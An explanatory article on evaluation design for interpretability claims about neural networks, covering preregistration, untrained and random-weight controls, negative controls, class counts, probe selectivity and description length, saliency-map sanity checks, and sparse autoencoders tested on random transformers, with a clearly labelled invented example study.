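# Evaluation design for capability claims: preregistration, untrained controls, negative controls and class counts in small machine-learning studies

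## Claims about what a network has learned, and four ways to test them

Evaluation design is the choice of what to measure in a study and what to compare the result with. It matters in machine learning because many claims about neural networks rest on small studies. One or a few researchers train a modest network, test it, and claim that it has learned the layout of a game board, a concept, or a way to report on its own internal state. The evidence is usually a score, and a high score can have causes other than the one claimed.

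Four practices could show that a claim about what a network has learned is wrong. Researchers can write down their prediction before they see the data (preregistration) and repeat the measurement on an untrained network of the same design (an untrained control). They can also run conditions in which the effect should be absent (negative controls) and report how many of the classes, meaning the possible answers, produce the score.

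### Weights, activations and probes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, an algorithm feeds the network one example after another and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The trained network processes an input through a series of layers, and the intermediate numbers, called activations, differ with every input. The seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, so runs with different seeds count as independent repetitions.

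A claim about internals is a claim that a network's activations or weights contain or use particular information. Researchers usually test such a claim with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations without changing the network. In an intervention, they change the activations or weights and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

In an invented study, a program writes four-sentence stories in which each sentence sends Ann or Bob to one of four rooms: kitchen, hall, bedroom or bathroom. A closing sentence begins "Ann is in the", and a small network learns to supply the last word. The researcher takes activations from a middle layer just before that word and trains a probe to predict Ann's room from them. The probe scores 85% on 100 new stories, and the researcher writes that the network "tracks where Ann is".

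### What the claim might mean

Read modestly, that sentence means only that Ann's room can be read out of the activations. In the notation of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a successful probe establishes that some function g in the allowed family of probes gives g(h) = c in at least a share 1 − ε of cases, where h is the activations and c is the property. Here ε is 0.15. The formula doesn't cover where the information came from or what the network does with it.

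A stronger claim is that training put the information there. A still stronger claim is that the network uses it. To test this, the researcher has to shift the activations from the pattern typical of "kitchen" to the one typical of "hall" and see whether the network's last word changes to match. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not have that effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes representational evidence, about what the activations encode, from mechanistic evidence, about whether the encoded information has causal effects, and ranks mechanistic evidence as the strongest support for claims about machine cognition. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) uses the label "present-only" for a signal that a probe can recover but whose causal use lacks sufficient evidence, which describes most results that rest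 on a probe alone.

The broadest reading is that the result holds outside the tested setting, for example with six rooms, differently worded stories or a larger network. This can be false even when an intervention has succeeded. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a preprint, describes this problem for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Even if a head matters to behaviour, carries readable information and has reversible effects when removed, researchers would still need matched interventions before giving it a named role.

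These four claims are increasingly ambitious, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A network may well use information that its architecture provides without training, and training may have taught only the final layers how to use it. Evidence that a network uses information therefore does not show what training contributed, and the researcher needs a separate comparison to measure that.

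### One score of 85%

With four rooms, blind guessing scores 25%, so a probe that scores 85% beats it by 60 points. But if Ann ends up in the kitchen in 60% of the stories, a probe that always outputs "kitchen" scores 60% without using its input. "Kitchen" is then the default answer, meaning one that a system can give whatever the input and that is correct for one class by accident. The 85% probe beats this default answer by only 25 points.

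Those 25 points may come from a single room. If the hall accounts for 25% of the stories, the bedroom for 10% and the bathroom for 5%, a probe that gets every kitchen and hall story right but never outputs the other two rooms scores 85%. A contributing class is one on which the system does better than both its controls and its default answer. The hall is the only one here, because the default answer already gets every kitchen story right. Counting contributing classes rules out the explanation that a default answer and one or two easy classes produced the whole score.

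Now suppose the researcher runs the same procedure on a network with random weights and gets 78%. The activations of such a network are the input scrambled by a fixed random calculation, and they retain traces of the recent words. A probe can learn to unscramble these traces, and the last room named in a story is often Ann's. The probe can therefore score 78% without the network having learned anything, and training accounts for the other seven points. Even that difference is uncertain, because with 100 test stories, and treating the two scores as independent, its standard error is about 5.5 points, and testing one trained network doesn't show how much the score varies from seed to seed.

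An untrained control tests whether the architecture, the form of the input and the probe could explain a result without any training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal hypothesis test which, for probing, eliminates some false discoveries and substantially reduces the size of effects in standard analyses. The remaining effect is sometimes very small. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a preprint about a network that generates candidate molecules, the researchers probed the trained network and an identical untrained one on the same 32,054 molecules. For drug-likeness, the property of most interest, the trained network scored 0.586 and the untrained one 0.581, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one on every property and did marginally better on molecular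 size and weight. Without the control, the probe scores would have looked like evidence of chemical knowledge, but the researchers did not interpret them that way.

The score of 85% is weaker evidence if it belongs to the best of twenty probes, say four settings on each of five layers, all scored on the same 100 stories. If all twenty have a true accuracy of 78%, each measured score will vary around that value with a standard error of about four points, and the highest of twenty independent scores will average near 86%. (Probes that share test stories also share some mistakes, which lowers the figure a little.) Selection alone could therefore account for the whole apparent gain from training. The researcher can avoid this by naming the layer and settings beforehand, or by choosing the probe on one set of stories and scoring it on another. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares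 small language models with recorded human brain responses, bases no primary result on a layer picked after scoring and labels any best-layer figures "descriptive".

Preregistration is the general form of that rule. The researcher fixes and dates the prediction, the measure and the pass mark before seeing the data. Analyses fixed this way are called confirmatory, and those chosen afterwards are called exploratory. Preregistration removes the explanation that the result came from choices the researcher made after seeing the results.

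None of this would reliably catch a fault in the stories. Suppose the program tends to send Bob wherever Ann already is. A network could then learn to supply the right word from Bob's movements, without following Ann. Stories in which only Bob moves make a negative control, because the text before the closing sentence contains nothing about Ann and a probe for her room should do no better than the default 60%. If it scores 80%, Bob's movements are giving away Ann's room. A shuffled-data control is a second network trained on the same sentences in scrambled order, so that the latest move no longer shows where anyone is. Negative controls rule out the explanation that something in the set-up produces the effect even without the claimed cause. In a positive control, the effect is certain to be present. If a probe cannot recover the last word of the input, for example, it is a weak probe, and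 its failure to find Ann would be little evidence that the network does not follow her.

### Drug trials and forking paths

Preregistration came out of medicine. *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence* traces the proposal to register trials in advance to 1986, as a remedy for publication bias, the tendency to publish successes and not failures. The United States made registration a legal requirement in 1997, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000. According to *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, the main committee of medical journal editors began requiring in 2005 that trials be registered before enrolling their first patient.

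Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 published later were registered, and 2 showed such a benefit. Other changes around 2000 could have played a part, though Kaplan and Irvin found that the trials used placebos about as often in both periods. Another of their findings doesn't depend on comparing the two periods. Twelve of the 25 registered trials had a significant positive result on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, so nearly half could have reported a success if the investigators had been free to choose their outcome afterwards.

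Psychologists and statisticians then showed how the same thing happens to people who are not trying to cheat. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write a statistical test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the analyst's choices: which cases to drop, how to group the answers, which comparison to make. If the analyst fixes φ in advance, the test can be interpreted in the usual way. An analyst who tries many values of φ and reports the best is fishing. In a third case, T(y; φ(y)), the analyst runs a single test, but the data have shaped the choices behind it, and other data would have led to a different, equally reasonable test. For example, one analyst who notices the probe confusing the bedroom with the hall might merge the two, while another might drop the stories in which Ann moves only once. Each has a decent reason and runs only one test, but both have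 picked from a large set of possible analyses without noticing, so they don't disclose the choice.

*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), the published version of the paper, describes how Brian Nosek and two colleagues checked their own finding. They had found a large, significant link between political extremism and a tendency to see shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they gathered a large new sample, having fixed the protocol and analysis beforehand. Based on their first estimate of the effect, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching p < 0.05, but the result was p = 0.59. Here p is the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no effect.

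Nosek later became the best-known advocate of preregistration. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) distinguish prediction, which new data can contradict, from "postdiction", an explanation fitted to data already seen. They complain that researchers routinely present postdictions as predictions, often sincerely, because hindsight makes results look obvious. They also stress that a p-value below 0.05 is weaker evidence when it comes from one of 20 or 200 tests than when it comes from the only test. If there is no real effect to find, twenty independent tests at that threshold will produce at least one "significant" result 64% of the time. Preregistration helps with this problem only if researchers report every test they registered.

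Nosek and colleagues acknowledge that the support for preregistration was largely theoretical and correlational when they wrote, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid inference does not require it. Machine-learning researchers have rarely tried it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, identified workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, which received few submissions, but no publishing venue that required preregistration.

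### Negative controls in epidemiology

Laboratory scientists have long run experiments with the key ingredient left out. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, brought the method to epidemiology, where researchers mostly observe people rather than experiment on them and so worry about hidden differences between groups. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin have fewer heart attacks. If they are also struck by lightning less often, the vitamin is unlikely to be the reason, and some difference in how they live probably explains both findings.

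*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates two conditions for a valid negative control. The claimed cause must have no effect in it, and it must be open to the same biases as the main comparison. The second condition is easier to forget, and strings of random letters would not meet it. They contain no information about Ann, but they contain none about Bob either, so a probe would fail on them and the leak would go unnoticed. The stories in which only Bob moves keep the vocabulary, the length and the leak. Bots and colleagues also want researchers to specify in advance what counts as a null result. For the probe, that might be any score within five points of 60%. Without such a rule, researchers hoping for a null result will tend to dismiss 66% as noise.

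A null result from a negative control does not guarantee the absence of bias. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* (2023) points out that two opposing biases can cancel each other, and that a non-null result can come from a bias other than the suspected one.

### Why researchers build small closed worlds

Ann's house is a small closed world, meaning a test setting with a short, fully listed set of objects, states or answers. Researchers like such settings because the correct answers are known and each run takes little compute. The program that wrote each story also recorded where Ann was, so nobody has to label anything by hand or argue about the labels. A team that could never train a large language model twice can train a small network under ten seeds and add the untrained and shuffled-data controls for each.

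With only four possible answers, a network can score well by giving a default answer. It can also memorise stories. Each of the four sentences has eight possible forms (two people, four rooms), so there are only 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences of moves, and a network trained on a few thousand stories could memorise a large part of them. A test story drawn at random may well have appeared in training. Researchers can test the network better by holding back a whole pattern from training, such as every story in which Ann goes from the bedroom to the bathroom, and testing on those stories.

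## Probes of language encoders: untrained networks and random labels

In the invented study of Ann's house, a probe scored 78% on a network with random weights. Language researchers began to report similar results from real studies in 2018, and for about two years they disagreed over how to interpret them. They wanted to know whether a network trained on ordinary text also learns grammar. They usually trained a probe to predict a word's part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) from the network's activations at that word. Probes often scored above 95%.

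### Encoders with random weights

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update an internal state, trained on one of four tasks: predicting the next word, translating English into German, producing the neighbouring sentences, or reproducing the input. They also included two networks with random weights. Their probe, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, received the state at a single word and predicted one of 45 part-of-speech tags or, in a harder task, one of 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word can combine with the words around it.

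They trained the probe on a standard set of labelled newspaper sentences, then on 10% of it, then on 1%. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, using the better layer of each network. The baseline gives every word its most frequent tag. The trained network is the language model trained on the most text, 63 million sentences.

| Task | Probe data | Baseline | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
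|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

Trained networks appear to beat untrained ones at part-of-speech tagging by 3 points or by 20, depending on how many labelled sentences the probe was trained on, with the same networks in both cases. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough examples uses the traces of nearby words in a random network's state to memorise which word combinations go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a network's state, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. The trained networks did better at tagging even though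 their states held less information about nearby words for the probe to memorise, which is decent evidence that training had added something.

Part of speech was easier to read from the first layer than from the second in most of the trained networks. The untrained networks showed the same pattern (about 94% against 90%), so the architecture is enough to explain it, and the difference is not evidence that training stores part of speech in the first layer. With the full probe data, every network trained to reproduce its input did worse than the untrained ones.

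Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, made a similar comparison for sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers. They built three encoders with random weights and tested them on ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or spotting paraphrases, using the same simple classifier each time. Compared with the best random encoder for each task, InferSent, which was trained on labelled pairs of sentences, scored 1.7 points higher on average. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points lower. Choosing the best random encoder separately for each task favours the random encoders only slightly, since InferSent leads the strongest single one by 1.8 points. The SkipThought result is less reliable because that encoder used older word vectors (the lists of numbers that stand for single words).

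These random encoders used pretrained word vectors, so the comparison measures only what training the encoder adds to those vectors. Wieting and Kiela concluded that the vectors supplied most of the performance. They also found that larger representations performed better. On a task of sorting questions by type, pooling the 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5%, while randomly expanding them to 4,096 dimensions gave 88.8%. An untrained control that is smaller than the trained network will therefore make training look more useful than it was.

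The effect of training also varied with the property being probed. Probes for identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained scored 97.1% with the random expansion and 79.9% with SkipThought. Probes for detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped scored 69.4% with SkipThought, 62.9% with the best random encoder and 57.3% with InferSent.

### Random labels for words

An untrained control changes the network and keeps the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task that changes the labels instead of the network. They worried that a probe might use the activations only to recognise the word and learn the rest from its labelled examples.

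1. List the word types in the corpus. A type is a distinct word, and each occurrence of it is a token.
2. Draw a random label for each type from the labels of the real task, in roughly their real proportions. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective in every sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict the random labels.
4. Score both probes on sentences they have not seen, and subtract. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

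The network cannot have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up. A probe can still predict them correctly in new sentences, because those sentences contain words from its training data.

Suppose the test sentences contain 200 tokens, of which 180 belong to types that the probe met in training. The most common label covers 40% of the words. A probe that purely memorises gets the 180 right and, by guessing the common label, 8 of the other 20, so it scores 188 out of 200, or 94%. Now compare two probes. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, gets 190 tokens right on the real task and 130 on the control task, for a selectivity of 95 − 65 = 30 points. A probe with a hidden layer gets 192 and 182, for a selectivity of 96 − 91 = 5. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it can also learn an almost complete dictionary of nonsense, so its 96%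 is weak evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the identity of the word. (It doesn't follow that the probe did memorise the real tags, only that it could have.)

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer above the word vectors in ELMo, a recurrent language model then in wide use. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

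Most of the probe's capacity was unnecessary. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, part-of-speech accuracy fell by only 0.1 points and selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, left selectivity at 4.1.

Hewitt and Liang also ran an untrained control, a network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. With the hidden-layer probe, it scored 97.1% on parts of speech, and ELMo's second layer scored 97.0%. Judged by accuracy alone, training seemed to have added nothing to that layer. But selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer. They reasoned that word identity is harder to recover from the trained layer, so a probe that does equally well there must be using something other than word identity. This is plausible, though with a selectivity of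 8.8 the probe still learned 88% of the random labels. The linear probe results are stronger evidence, with a selectivity of 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer.

The untrained-network control tests whether training matters, and the random-label control tests whether the probe can memorise. Passing one is little evidence of passing the other. For example, the linear probe was also fairly selective on the untrained network, where it scored 96.3%.

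Random labels are less useful in a small closed world. If the researcher in Ann's house assigns a random room to each of the eight possible last moves, even a linear probe may learn all eight assignments, and selectivity will be near zero or negative whatever the network has learned. She would do better to label something with more values, such as the last two moves together, which have 64 combinations.

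### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought that the whole attempt to restrain probes was a mistake. They defined what a probe should measure as the mutual information between the tag T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after making perfect use of the activations. A real probe is imperfect, so its average loss in bits is at least H(T | R), and H(T) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the tag. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" can both be true.

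Their next argument is more damaging to probing in general. If a network gives different activations to every different sentence, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The proof doesn't depend on training, so a random network that keeps sentences distinct has as much of this information as a trained network that does.

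Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control task. Its best solution is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. They noted that random labels remove ambiguity, because a control task gives a word the same label every time, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

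They proposed replacing random labels with a comparison between the activations and something simpler computed from them, such as the word without its context. They tested a multilingual version of BERT, another language model, in eleven languages against fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 and fastText to 0.39, so context removed a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On the grammatical relations between words, it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%.

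In the other six languages, the estimated gain on parts of speech was slightly negative. This is impossible in theory, because anyone with BERT's activations can in principle work out the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data. That is surely right, but it makes the theory less useful in practice. If strong probes trained on tens of thousands of examples cannot extract information that is provably there, then probe scores measure how easily information can be extracted, which is what many researchers who preferred small probes had cared about. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction should be studied, but left others to define it.

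### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both hold the activations but only the sender holds the labels. With four equally likely rooms and no probe, each label takes 2 bits. With a probe that gives the right room a probability p, the label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

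The receiver needs the probe as well, and a complicated probe should cost more. In the "online" version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels at full price. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For n labels from K classes, cut into blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the total is

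L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels of block i + 1)

where p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first t_i labels and the sum runs over i from 1 to S − 1. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it early and the later blocks are cheap. If the probe has to memorise, it keeps paying. Zhang and Bowman had compared three amounts of probe data by hand, and this total in effect adds up the whole learning curve. Voita and Titov also tried a second version that charges directly for the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

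On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real part-of-speech labels (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 173. One layer up, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones took 96.

They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. In that experiment, which used a larger set of labels, the trained first layer scored 97.8% on parts of speech and the random one 95.7%. The code lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained layer, 294 for the random one and 462 for the word vectors alone. Randomly mixing in the neighbouring words therefore saved 168 kilobits, and training saved a further 102, although it raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Two runs of the probe with different seeds ranked ELMo's two upper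 layers in opposite orders by accuracy, but the layers' code lengths were clearly different.

The measure still needs controls, because a total of 192 kilobits means little without a comparison such as 294 or 462 kilobits.

### Controls for probes of large language models

Researchers now apply both controls to large language models, mostly in preprints. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) uses a language model with random weights as the floor for its probe scores. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) uses probes to separate passages that a model has memorised from passages it has not. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, the signal averaged +0.323 across layers, compared with +0.188 on a copy with random weights. The random copy has memorised nothing, so nearly three fifths of the trained model's average must come from the passages, the architecture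 or the probe. The two networks differ more clearly when compared layer by layer. The signal in the random copy peaked at the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, while in the trained model it peaked at the fourth (+0.643) and was still +0.241 at the sixth. This test used a pool of only seven sequences, so the layer pattern needs to be replicated.

The random-label test has changed more, because the shortcut in a modern study is often something other than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether transplanting a state into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real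 labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only clue. The measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than their shuffled controls.

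Other studies leave out the feature that made random labels a test of memorising, which is that every occurrence of a word type gets the same label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as random labels for inputs and doesn't mention word types. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) shuffles the labels of individual examples before fitting its probe, and reports an accuracy of 0.4875 with two classes. But when each example has its own random label, learning one label doesn't help predict another, so any probe will score near chance on new examples however much it can memorise. This check can catch a mistake such as scoring the probe on its own training data, but a score near chance is not evidence that the probe is too weak to memorise. The same study's other baseline, a classifier that is given only which words the prompt contains, is a better check.

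An ordinary held-out test is enough to detect some memorising. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of them scored below 10% on test data. Hewitt and Liang's control is for memorising that a held-out test misses because the same items appear in both the training and test data.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks do not apply to its letter-counting probes, because a probe given only a word's identity has no basis for counting. This holds only if the test words were not in the probe's training data. Otherwise, the probe can memorise the number of r's in each word, just as it can memorise a random label.

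Low selectivity can also mislead. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed language models for the inflection of German words and for the lexeme, the dictionary word behind each form. In Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes for inflection had selectivities from 0.286 to 0.597, depending on the layer, while those for the lexeme never exceeded 0.113. This is probably because a word's form nearly determines its lexeme, so real labels are hardly easier to learn than random ones, even where the activations encode the lexeme well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem with a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that the control score may partly reflect what the model's representations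 make easy to learn, and not only the capacity of the probe.

Researchers can also limit memorising by training the probe on very little data, as Zhang and Bowman did with 1% of their training set. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish five relations, such as "child of", from five examples of each. Their best probes reached 91% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. With only 25 examples, a probe has little chance to memorise which words go with which labels, but a single word in the sentence could still give the relation away. Popovič and Färber traced the probes' decisions back to individual words and found that only a small fraction of the errors were consistent with reliance on such words.

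## Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders applied to random networks

Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, and sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into pieces that people can label. Unlike a probe, which tests for a property the researcher named beforehand, such as part of speech, these methods produce explanations, and a person or a language model then judges whether they make sense. Researchers have applied both methods to networks with random weights, and the explanations often looked about as good as those for trained networks.

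### Saliency maps

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values x to compute a score S for each class, such as "junco", a small bird. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, E(x) = ∂S/∂x, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel. Displayed as an image, the map might suggest whether the classifier relied on the bird or on the branch behind it.

Raw gradients look noisy, and several methods modify them. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero while working backwards through the network. GradCAM computes which regions of the last convolutional layer raised the score, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that result by the guided backpropagation map. "Gradient times input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar with gradients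 averaged over scaled versions of the image.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods on Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the trained weights with random ones in stages, from the output down, until no trained weights remained (17 steps for Inception v3). After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the trained weights are replaced.

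The gradient and GradCAM maps did change. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same, even when every weight was random.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of the bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute saliency stayed similar. But when the ranking included sign (whether a pixel raised or lowered the score), its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A four-pixel image with values (0, 0, 1, 0.5), where the two zeros are black background, shows why. If the trained gradients are (2, −1, 3, −2), the map is (0, 0, 3, −1). If random weights give gradients of (−4, 1, −2, 3), the map is (0, 0, −2, 1.5). The signs have reversed, but in absolute value the background is still blank and the same two pixels still stand out.

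In a second test, a shuffled-data control, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they got more than 95% of those images right. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images they did no better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and the digit was still visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. If a map of a medical scan looked the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

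Edges make up much of these maps. An edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions, uses no network, yet its output closely resembles a guided backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, in which the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter outputs are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch and changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces outlines. A viewer who sees a bird outlined can easily mistake the outline for evidence that the classifier has found the bird.

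Passing the tests is weak evidence for a method. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w, so it changes whenever the weights do and passes automatically. Passing shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it identifies the right pixels.

Failing the tests is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight-randomisation test depend on the images. If each image contains one object on a plain background, a good map of the trained network will highlight that object, and so may a map of a network that responds to anything that isn't background. The two maps will then look alike even if the method depends on the weights. The paper instead used images containing a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape, so that the correct maps would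 differ. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed this version of the test. The plain gradient also passed, and the paper found no reason in such tests to prefer either method.

On ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation produces maps that look the same whether or not the network has been trained, so a sensible-looking map is not evidence of what the network learned. The evidence does not support the broader claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network.

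### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers want to know which concepts a language model's activations represent, but they rarely have a full list to probe for. The popular superposition hypothesis is that a network represents far more concepts than it has activations in a layer. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the activations, and only a few concepts are active at a time.

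A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activations x, a list of n numbers, into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

Each entry z_j is a latent, d_j is that latent's direction, and b is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping z sparse, either by penalising its size or by allowing only a fixed number k of non-zero entries. Training uses no labels. If a latent is active only on words about deadlines, researchers may name it "deadlines" and infer that the model has a concept of deadlines.

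An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so a language model usually labels them. It reads passages on which a latent is most active and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages. The accuracy of those predictions is the automated interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured this score on random networks. They used the Pythia family of transformers (the architecture behind most language models), with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. A transformer first converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called its embedding, and later layers then process the embeddings. Heap and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on activations from several layers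 of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with every weight random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding of every token with fresh random numbers each time the token occurred

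Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, wrote descriptions for 100 latents per autoencoder. It then judged whether each latent was active on highlighted words in other passages. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the score curves of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap was narrower in larger models.

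The random versions, which had consistent tokens but no training, scored high, while the trained noise control, which lacked consistent tokens, did not. A latent that responds to one word is easy to describe and predict, and even an untrained network gives the same word similar activations each time.

Standard reconstruction measures, such as the share of variance explained, were also broadly similar for trained and random versions. The automated interpretability score was insensitive even to the autoencoder's quality. Heap and colleagues trained very small autoencoders on the one-billion-weight model, and the scores barely changed even though these autoencoders reconstructed the activations clearly worse.

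One measure did separate the versions. For each latent, let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t, across the passages where it is most active. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over four tokens has 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and tended to stay low in the random ones. It was highest in the noise control, whose latents were active on scattered tokens for no describable reason, so high entropy alone does not indicate abstraction. High entropy combined with a high interpretability score is more informative. Some latents in the trained model had both, but in the random versions the score tended to fall as entropy rose.

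Individual latents show the difference. In a random version that kept the trained embeddings, one latent was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. In the trained model, one was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. But the published sample also includes a trained latent that is no easier to interpret than the "lat" one. It was active on a fragment of a programming term, an unprintable symbol and part of a file path.

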